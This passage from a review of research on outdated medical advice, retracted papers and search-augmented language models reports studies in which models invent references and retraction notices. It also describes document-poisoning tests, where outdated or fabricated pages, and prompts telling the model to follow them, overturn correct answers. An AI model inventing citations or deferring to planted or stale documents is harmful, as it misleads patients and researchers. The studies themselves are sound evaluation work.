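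The effect of search ranged from a 3-point loss to a 14-point gain, but the 14-point gain was on past guidance. On current guidance, which most patients need, the largest gain was 5.6 points, and two of the four combinations did worse than the model alone.

Guan and colleagues describe in detail one failure, on a question about Spanish advice on follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The system found the right guideline and still answered incorrectly, which they attribute mainly to conflicting information in the other documents it retrieved. But one of the logged searches returned only the guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule, so missing text may also have contributed.

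### Two versions of a COVID-19 guideline

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* concludes instead that the cutoff matters most. The researchers generated 363 multiple-choice questions from recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline on treating COVID-19. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with cutoffs before June 2023, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have later cutoffs and all scored above 90%. A June 2026 version of the study, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?*, attributes the improvement to newer data alone.

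This comparison can't isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the models with later cutoffs were also newer and more capable. Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many weights as Llama 2 13B. The newer models would probably also have done better on advice that never changed, and testing all the models on such advice would show how much of the gap came from general ability.

COVID-19 is also an unusual subject because nobody wrote about treating it before 2020. Decades of older text did not repeat the advice of August 2021, so both explanations predict that models would catch up quickly. The two versions are numbered 5 and 11, which implies that the society issued several others in between, so some of the "new" advice had probably circulated well before June 2023. Even so, GPT-4o's training text ended only four months after the later version appeared, which suggests that models can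 learn new advice quickly when people write about it a lot.

### Accepting advice that nobody gave

Models also accept wrong advice that was never current. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 195 recommendations from current guidelines on HIV and diabetes. The researchers wrote a contradictory version of each by changing, for example, a threshold, a drug or the patients it applied to. A language model then turned the recommendations into 4,290 patient scenarios for the test, called ConflictMedQA, half with the current advice and half with the altered version.

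GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the altered ones. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models endorsed 92% and rejected 28%, respectively. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the altered recommendations. Among pairs in which a model endorsed at least one version, Ministral also had the lowest rate of endorsing both, at 34%.

Wu, Xu and colleagues intended the altered versions to represent outdated advice, but they invented these versions, so little old text is likely to recommend them. Neither the cutoff nor the mass of older text can readily explain why GPT-4o accepted 60% of them. More likely, models tend to accept any plausible recommendation they are given. ConflictMedQA is therefore most useful as a control. If a model accepted 60% of real superseded advice in a similar test, that alone would not show that it remembered any of that advice.

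The researchers tried two remedies. In one, a program retrieved two recommendations from a database of the 195 correct ones and added them to the prompt. The other was direct preference optimisation, a kind of training that uses pairs of responses and makes one of each pair more likely and the other less likely. Here it favoured endorsing the current advice over endorsing the altered version. These are the rates at which two small models endorsed both versions of a recommendation:

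| Remedy | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Retrieval only | 70% | 40% |
| Retrieval and preference training | 26% | 10% |

Preference training without retrieval barely helped Llama, which still endorsed both versions 43% of the time. Retrieval alone made both of these models worse, although it reduced contradictions in most of the others. The results from combining the two methods are a best case, because the database held only correct advice and the training used the same altered recommendations as the test. To do this for real guidelines, a developer would need a list of the advice that panels have replaced.

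### An experiment to settle it

When medical advice changed before a model's cutoff, the evidence suggests that outdated answers are more likely to come from the balance of older and newer text than from the cutoff. The cutoff matters for later changes, as the news questions show, but it cannot explain why accuracy on reviews and guidelines starts to fall years before it. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that models struggled with recent reversals because the new answers had not yet spread. If they are right, the cutoff cannot explain their results either.

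How the balance of old and new text causes the problem is less certain. New answers may be too rare for a model to learn, or old answers may override new ones that it has learned. The Korean words show that rarity alone can cause problems. Two other results suggest that old answers override new ones, though neither is conclusive. GPT-5 chose outdated advice more often than distractors, and Zhao and colleagues got Llama 2 to give newer answers.

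Researchers would have to train models that differ only in their mix of old and new text to separate these possibilities. Models with strict cutoffs already exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 historical events to check whether a model trained on text from before 1913 had picked up any later information. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models whose training text ends in different years from 2011 to 2022. But a later cutoff also adds more text with the new answers, so the models in a series like this differ in both their cutoff date and their mix of old and new text.

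A better experiment would start with a few hundred recommendations that changed around 2015. Researchers would find the documents that give the old or new version of each, then train three models on text up to 2018. One would see all the documents, one would see few of those with the old advice, and one would see extra copies of those with the new advice. Unrelated text from the same years would keep the total amount equal. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in how often the models give the new advice:

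| Training text | Only the cutoff matters | New answers are too rare | Old answers override new ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All documents | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |
| Few with the old advice | Usually | Seldom | More often |
| Extra copies of the new advice | Usually | More often | More often |

Training three large models would be expensive, but a cheaper version could use small models and invented facts, as Chang and colleagues did. Researchers could insert an old answer 100 times and a conflicting new answer 10, 50 or 100 times, then repeat the test with 1,000 copies of the old answer. If the model switched after the same number of new copies in both tests, developers could correct it by repeating new guidelines in the training text. If the number of new copies needed rose in proportion to the old ones, developers would also need to find and remove the old leaflets.

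## Do models know which studies have been retracted?

Retractions are easier to test than revised guidelines, because people can argue about which patients a guideline's new advice covers and when the old advice stopped applying. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a dated notice that names the paper, so researchers can ask a model about papers retracted well before its training cutoff. This rules out the cutoff as the reason if the model doesn't know about a retraction.

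### What a retraction withdraws

A retraction withdraws a paper's support for a claim, but it does not prove the claim false. In *Retracted* (2023), a notice about a paper on detecting cancer in CT scans, the publisher Hindawi wrote that it had found manipulation of peer review and could not "vouch for the reliability or integrity" of the article. It did not claim that the detection method failed. The distinction is even clearer with plagiarism, because copying a sentence is misconduct but does not change whether the sentence is true. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2007 cancer paper that a journal retracted within ten months because it contained whole sentences from an earlier article. More than a hundred later papers cited it anyway.

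When a journal retracts a paper because its data are unreliable, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of the paper's claim should return to what it was without the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4 and a trial multiplies those odds by eight, raising the claim's probability from 20% to 67%. If the journal then retracts the trial, the probability returns to 20%. It would fall further only if there were also evidence against the claim. A model that repeats a retracted paper's claim may therefore still be right, but it should not cite the paper as support without a warning.

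### Why the claim outlives the notice

*Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) tracked online mentions over nearly ten years and found that discussion of most retracted papers had largely ended before journals retracted them. These papers had also received more attention after publication than other papers, even from news outlets. The web text used to train a model is therefore likely to include many pages that report a retracted finding and few that report the retraction.

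Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training text, is slow to correct citations of retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 such citations on 900 English pages. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the article's text. Using the pages' revision histories, the researchers found that these citations went uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years once the paper was both retracted and on the page.

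In a study of Wikipedia citations to retracted papers, researchers counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text. They did not count warnings in the reference list, because casual readers seldom look there. Some pages with uncorrected citations therefore did carry a notice that a model could have learned from. A program called RetractionBot adds many of those notices, and editors tended to correct a citation sooner once the bot had flagged it. They were slower to correct citations to papers that other scientists had cited often. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences but 1,846 days, or about five years, in the health sciences.

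Scientists rarely mention retractions either. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Notorious papers are an exception. An earlier study they summarise found that 72% of citations of Wakefield's MMR paper from 2011 to 2018 mentioned its retraction.

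*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of the 792 retracted papers with at least one citation were cited more often after retraction than before. This may be partly because some papers were retracted quickly, which left little time for earlier citations.

Unmarked copies add to the problem. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that 98 of 120 sampled retracted papers had a clear retraction label on at least one public copy. Other copies of the same papers may have had no label.

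### Whether a model mentions the retraction unprompted

A model might know about a retraction and still not mention it, so researchers have to test the two separately. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model raises such problems without being asked. The researchers chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, official expressions of concern or public criticism. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to grade the research on the four-star scale that Britain uses to assess its universities.

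None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. The model gave 73% of the papers an average of at least three stars ("internationally excellent"). The model's training cutoff can't explain this, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after it.

The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave each about one star. It may have scored them low because the papers had been withdrawn, or because the notices contained no research to grade.

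Grading a paper tests only indirectly for knowledge of its retraction, so Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, since those problems do not undermine the findings. About two-thirds of the answers endorsed the claim at least in part. One claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a single forged fossil. The journal had retracted that paper in 2012, more than a decade before the test. The model's answers were more cautious about some prominent health claims, and they consistently cast doubt on three about COVID-19.

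Some of the claims may be true, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate. The researchers also did not test claims from sound papers for comparison. Models often accept plausible but unsupported statements, as GPT-4o did with invented medical advice, so some of these endorsements may be unrelated to the retracted papers.

### Whether it knows when asked

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three models without web access whether 161 papers from the earlier set had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16%, and a version of DeepSeek R1 12%. These were high-profile retractions, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

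However, the prompt may have made the models seem to know less than they did. It instructed them to answer about each paper "from its title and abstract", and many replied that the text did not indicate a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would have looked for a label in the text and ignored what it remembered.

All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, when chance would have produced fewer than one such overlap, so the correct answers were not just lucky guesses. All three missed 125 others. This pattern would make sense if the models had learned about the most widely discussed retractions from similar web pages. Thelwall suggests that models may forget most other retractions, or store them in a way that a title and abstract do not trigger.

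Thelwall also asked the models about some 34,000 ordinary articles from eight journals, and they rarely called one retracted by mistake. Working from titles and abstracts, they did so in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. With the full text, the rate was 0.11%.

On average, the models labeled 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the ordinary ones as retracted, so a retracted paper was about 260 times as likely to get that label. Suppose that one in every 1,000 papers a researcher checks has been retracted. If a model labels a paper as retracted, the probability that it really is rises from 0.1% to about 21%. That is a good reason to look the paper up, though most such warnings would still be false. If the model labels the paper as not retracted, the probability that it has been retracted falls only from 0.1% to about 0.085%, which is little reassurance.

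Even when a model is right about a retraction, its explanation may be wrong. Gemma correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted, but gave data fabrication as one of the reasons. The journal's notice instead cited the paper's inaccurate account of its materials, measurements and data processing. Another retraction notice was entirely made up by a model, for a sound mathematics paper that had not been retracted. The model invented an accusation of plagiarism and named a journal that had never published the paper.

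The false alarms do not seem to come from models noticing real mistakes. When Thelwall asked the three models whether the ordinary articles contained clear errors in their methods, all of them reported errors in most of the articles, and Gemma did so for nearly every one. Errors reported this often cannot help a model pick out the papers that a journal would retract.

### Sorting a reference list

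Models wrongly flag papers as retracted much more often when those papers resemble retracted ones. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the work of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 of Boldt's retracted papers, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt.

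On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by other people with his name. A likely explanation is that the chatbots had learned about Boldt's reputation but not about each paper, and some applied that reputation to anyone with his name.

On this list, a model was less than three times as likely to flag one of Boldt's retracted papers as one of his sound ones, compared with 260 times in Thelwall's test. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the choice of sound papers probably accounts for much of the gap. Few of Thelwall's ordinary articles would have given a model any reason for suspicion. Someone checking a reference list is more likely to be worried about an author like Boldt, and a model's memory helps least with such authors.

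Three months later, Metze's team repeated the test with seven of the chatbots and got different answers. Some now hedged, for example by describing a paper as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such replies useless in practice. They could still be useful if they flagged the right papers, but they save no time if readers have to check the unflagged papers too.

### Tools that can search

A model that can search the web can find a retraction notice without having to remember the retraction. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers on record, including Wakefield's, and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and why.

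A tool handled a paper correctly only if it got all five answers right. The table also shows how many of the 15 papers each tool included without a warning in its overview or list of articles.

| Tool | All five answers right | Included without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
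| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are designed for research, but none handled any paper correctly. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools search databases that are not regularly updated with new retractions. They tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately and report in a preprint of the study that it got everything right for 2 of 13 papers.

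The scoring requires a tool to get all five answers right, which makes the tools look worse than they would on any single question. A tool with an 88% chance of getting each answer right, and with unrelated errors, would get all five right 53% of the time, which is ChatGPT 5's score. The researchers also marked vague descriptions such as "controversial" as wrong, which is reasonable because they would not tell a reader that the journal had withdrawn the paper.

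The scoring was generous in other ways. A tool could pass the first two questions by leaving the paper out, perhaps because it had never found it. The last question asked why the paper had been retracted, which revealed the answer to the question before it.

With only 15 papers tested, ChatGPT 5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so its lead over Claude is weak evidence that it performs better. Chance is less likely to explain its lead over the three research tools, which failed on all 45 of their combined attempts.

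One of the 15 papers, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, shows why a retraction needs explaining as well as flagging. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of flaws in how participants had been assigned to diets, and at the same time published a corrected analysis with a similar conclusion. If a tool left the trial out of an overview, readers would miss useful evidence, but if it cited only the original, they would be sent to the wrong version.

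Two studies by overlapping teams looked at whether chatbots use retracted papers in their answers. The larger one, by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" These were the results:

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Noted the retraction | Invented a reference |
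| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 or 47 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The questions were written to lead to the retracted papers, so using one was a mistake only if the model didn't warn the user. ChatGPT gave a warning in just over 60% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok did in 46%. DeepSeek seldom cited a retracted paper, but only because it made up a reference instead. None of the models said that any of 20 sound papers had been retracted, but 20 is too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

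In the smaller study, ChatGPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues give a conflicting account of the same study, saying it found unacknowledged use of retracted work in more than 70% of prompts.

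All the models and tools in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at searching and checking their own work, so late-2026 models would probably do better, but these results cannot show by how much.

### Checking a database

The most direct remedy is to check every paper a tool retrieves against a list of retractions. Retraction Watch maintains the best-known list, which anyone can download. Each entry includes the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier for published articles, so a simple program can do the check without relying on the model's memory.

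A before-and-after test suggests that this works. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the 21 imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five. The company may have made other changes in those two months, but the drop is what one would expect if the new data filtered out most of the retracted papers.

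The five that remained show that any list has limits. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, does not call its database comprehensive, because people have to enter records by hand to keep it accurate. Publishers also label retractions in different ways.

A tool can also find a warning and then fail to pass it on. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes several such failures in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* He tested research tools on one widely discussed retraction and one that had attracted almost no comment. Ai2 ScholarQA explained the well-known retraction but summarised the other paper without a warning, probably because it relied on later articles about each paper. Undermind did the reverse, giving a warning only when the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED". Research agents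 from OpenAI and Google, which search the whole web, identified both retractions. Two papers are far too few to rank the tools, but they show that a tool can do well on a famous case and fail on an obscure one.

Uploaded files bypass these checks. When Tay gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a PDF of a retracted paper and asked for a summary, neither gave a warning, even when the file had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. He recommends that tools extract the DOI from each uploaded file and look it up, and that they exclude retracted papers from searches by default. If a user needs a retracted paper, for example to study its history, the tool should use ordinary software to label it as retracted, and should give the model the retraction notice along with the paper.

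Developers would have more reason to add these checks if benchmarks penalised tools that lacked them. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for this purpose:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

Suppose an answer supports its claims with ten citations, two of them to retracted papers that it presents as sound. It scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Adding a warning to one of the two would raise the score to 0.9. If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1.

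The score is easy to calculate from public databases, but Chauhan has not yet tested it on any system. Because retractions are so rare, a tool citing broadly from the medical literature might score about 0.998 without checking for them. A benchmark would therefore need questions on subjects where retracted papers are common. A tool could also reach 0.9 in the example by adding ten more sound citations instead of a warning.

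A more serious problem is that tools can score well by not citing real papers. An answer that repeats the false cheetah claim from memory, with no citation, scores a perfect 1. So does an answer with an invented reference, because a paper that doesn't exist can't have been retracted. DeepSeek V3 would therefore beat ChatGPT-4o on the stem-cell questions, even though ChatGPT usually found the right paper and often warned that it had been retracted. A useful benchmark would also need to check that each reference exists and test whether the model repeats discredited claims without citing anything.

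## Does search correct an out-of-date model?

Search usually helps. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, with and without web search, on 144 questions about fast-changing facts in sport, finance, politics and other subjects. Every model did better with search. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, though two open models gained less than five percentage points.

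The gain depended heavily on the search tool, as these accuracy figures for two of the models show:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four search tools than with no search. It may work best with its own developer's tool. But it could also answer almost half of the questions from memory, so it had more correct answers to lose to poor search results than Qwen, which improved with every tool.

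In medicine, the gain from search seems to be smaller. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on advice that had changed only months earlier. The researchers compared the December 2025 and September 2026 texts of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and found substantive changes in 140 topics. One language model turned the changes into 630 patient cases, and another graded the answers against the new advice. On a separate set of cases, this grader matched physicians' scores 89% of the time.

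The Gemini models averaged 70.9% without help. Search added 4.6 points, less than a third of the 15.0 points gained by putting the revised text directly into the prompt. When the researchers supplied the superseded text instead, every model scored well below what it had without help.

Each model in this test wrote its search queries once and received a single batch of results. An agent that searches repeatedly might do better, but the agents that Guan and colleagues tested gained at most 5.6 points on current guidelines.

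### Finding the right page and still getting it wrong

A wrong answer after a search can come from a bad query, bad results or bad reasoning about good results. Hu and colleagues wrote TREKTrace, a program in the TREK set of tools, to identify the cause. For each wrong answer, the program starts with one or more pages known to contain the right answer and runs two tests.

The first test checks whether the search returned those pages, or others with the same facts. If not, a language model checks whether the queries specified the right person, date and fact. The program records a search failure if they did and a query failure if they did not.

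The second test runs whether or not the search succeeded. The program asks the model the question again with only the pages that contain the answer. If the model still gets it wrong, it has misread the evidence. If it gets the answer right, the program puts back everything the original search returned and asks once more. A wrong answer now means the other pages misled the model, which Hu and colleagues call distraction. A single wrong answer can therefore count as both a search failure and a reasoning failure.

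The researchers first excluded cases where the reference answer or the grading was wrong. Most of the faulty reference answers were out of date. Of GPT-5.4's remaining failures, 88.9% involved reasoning after the search, and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main cause, although misreading became more common on harder questions. These percentages appear to rest on only 18 failures by GPT-5.4 and 26 by Gemini, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

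Pages that were each correct at some time can mislead a model when it reads them together. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, showed this with older models and questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They repeated the questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly from memory, this time giving it the latest Wikipedia page on each person, which typically mentions earlier answers as well as the current one. The model got only 76% of them right with the full page, and 90% when a program retrieved only the most relevant passages from it.

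Özer and Yıldız also had the models turn each page into short dated entries, such as a player, a team and a year, and answer from the matching entries. This worked no better than ordinary retrieval for Llama 3.1 70B, but the smaller Llama 3 8B kept 92% of its correct answers, compared with 82% when it retrieved from the latest page.

Models often apply only part of a change even when the right document is in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with text from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included all the clinically relevant details of the change in only 77.9%. Many of the omissions must have been minor, since 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct.

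Telling a model to put the new evidence first made little difference. With this instruction, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully applied the change went from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance.

Long documents make this harder. On a broader set of 3,200 cases, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that all seven Gemini models did better with the relevant section of a guideline than with the whole text, which also covers other patients and other stages of treatment. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% unaided and 96.2% with the right section. It also had trouble choosing the right guideline when the patient had no diagnosis. When it could pick up to five titles from a library of 354, it included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions about what was wrong with the patient.

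### Why the newest page can be wrong

If old pages mislead a model, it could trust the newest page instead. This rule works on two earlier tests that Hu and colleagues examined, because nearly all the misleading documents in them are older than the correct one. They therefore built a test in which the rule often fails. Each question comes with a fixed set of documents containing the correct pages and up to 20 misleading ones.

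One question concerns the record for Album of the Year awards. An outdated page reports that two sound engineers are tied with four wins each, which was true until February 2024. A newer page states that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is correct but answers a different question. A republished page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date, and a fabricated page gives the record to someone else. These are the accuracy figures for two models:

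| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With republished and fabricated pages too | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages with their web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

The number of misleading pages was similar throughout, so the drop comes mainly from their type. Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by about six points. Adding republished and fabricated pages lowered scores much more, even though these pages had obviously suspicious, invented web addresses. The test does not separate the effect of republished pages from that of fabricated ones. It is also harsher than most real searches, since about half of the misleading pages were deliberately deceptive.

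The models relied heavily on a page's date and web address, which is sensible only if these are accurate. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and deceptive pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

Asking GPT-5.4-mini to check each page for relevance and reliability before answering raised its score on the set with deceptive pages from 43.1% to 57.6%, whereas ranking the pages by relevance and date lowered it to 40.3%. The model could evidently judge the pages better than it did when answering directly. Its score was still 13 points below what it achieved with the correct pages alone.

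A page can also be genuine and recent but wrong for the user's region. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that guidance for the wrong region sharply lowered the Gemini models' scores. A parent in London may likewise get a worse answer if the search returns a current American page.

### When an outdated document overturns a correct answer

The studies so far mix several kinds of misleading page. Ahmed and colleagues isolated one kind, genuine documents that have gone out of date, and measured how often such a document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They call this stale-document poisoning, although nobody has tampered with the document.

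The study used 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each was verified against dated official sources, and a question and two short documents were written for it, one with the current answer and one with the outdated answer. The documents consisted of little more than a year and a recommendation, so a model had no supporting argument to assess.

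Their first measure, the poisoning rate, is the share of a model's correct answers that an outdated document overturns. Let E be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with no document, and |E| the number of them. Then

P = (1 / |E|) × Σ 1[a(i) ≠ c(i)]

where the sum runs over the questions i in E, a(i) is the model's answer after reading the outdated document, and c(i) is the current answer. The bracketed term counts 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Leaving out questions that the model already got wrong ensures that P measures only the harm done by the document.

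The wording of the prompt had a large effect. In some versions, the heading called the outdated document "most current". In some, the prompt told the model that if the document "conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". These are the poisoning rates for two small models on about 50 medical questions each:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document with its year | 37% | 30% |
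| Document labelled "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Document with its year, and an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| Both the label and the instruction | 76% | 66% |

A single old recommendation therefore overturned about a third of the models' correct answers even when nothing in the prompt favoured it, and the instruction roughly doubled that share. Many developers give such instructions because they want their models to use retrieved documents.

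With both the label and the instruction, four open models had poisoning rates of 66% to 91% in medicine, 41% to 54% in platform policy, 20% to 62% in law and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models were not reliably safer. In medicine, Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 91%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

After reading a current document, six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly and corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use retrieved evidence but cannot tell when to trust it. However, the prompts also told the models to follow the document, so these results should be compared with the 66% to 91% above. A model that follows both old and new documents under that instruction is doing what the prompt asked. Ahmed and colleagues give no figure for current documents without the instruction, which would show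 whether models trust new documents more than old ones without being told to follow either.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking result. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, and one outdated document overturned 74 of those answers, or 89%. That is far above the 30% and 37% for the small models, but GPT-5.5 was very probably told to follow the document, since the paper gives that instruction as the standard wording for its behavioural tests. That would make its result comparable to those of the large open models, at 85% and 91%. The result suggests that a more capable model is no better protected against a bad instruction, but it does not show how GPT-5.5 would treat an old document without that instruction. Outside medicine, it gave up a much smaller share of its correct answers, including 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software.

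### Telling a model when the advice expired

Readers can't tell from a document's date alone whether its advice still holds. The American Academy of Pediatrics' old peanut advice, for example, dates from 2000 but stopped applying in 2008.

Ahmed and colleagues tested which of these dates models need. They chose 50 reversals that official sources clearly dated. For each reversal, they showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, which fell before the reversal in one case and after it in the other. The model chose between the old answer and the new one. In the peanut case, the old answer would be right for a question dated 2005 and wrong for one dated 2010.

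Their second measure, which they call the applicability gap, is

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

where R(valid) is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the document is still valid, and R(expired) is the same share after the boundary. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the change of date scores 0.

The researchers ran the test in three versions. The first gave only the dates, the second added a sentence stating when the advice stopped applying, and the third put this information in a small table. No version included an instruction to follow the document.

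| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. When the prompt stated when the advice had expired, each model made the switch on at least 47.

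The poor results with dates alone are partly excusable because a ten-year-old recommendation may still be in force, and a model with no other information on the subject has little basis for rejecting it. A model that can recall the newer answer does have a basis, but the test did not select questions for which models could do so. The good results also come from an easier task, since a model given an expiry date only has to compare two dates. Large models evidently use an expiry date when given one, but these results don't show whether they can work out for themselves that a recommendation has expired.

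Measurements inside the two large models fit this reading. When the researchers copied the internal activations for the question's date from the "valid" version of a prompt into the "expired" version, the model's preference moved back toward the old answer about as much as if they had changed the date itself. Copying the activations for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the same components also helped the models compare ordinary numbers, so the models seem to use a general method of comparison rather than one specific to outdated evidence.

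A model may label a document as outdated and still repeat its answer. When asked to classify the medical documents, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it gave the superseded answer to 32 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without the document.

### Ranking by date

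Developers could instead try to keep old documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that reorders search results with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely a document's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document explicitly mentions that one recommendation replaces another, and 0 otherwise.

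Suppose a collection covers 2000 to 2025 and a parent asks about peanut. With invented similarity values, three documents might score as follows:

| Document | Similarity | Recency | Replacement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaflet from 2005 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Guideline from 2017 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.74 |
| The same leaflet, reposted in 2025 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

The formula correctly ranks the guideline above the old leaflet, even though the leaflet's wording is closer to the question. But once the clinic reposts the leaflet with a new date, the leaflet ranks first.

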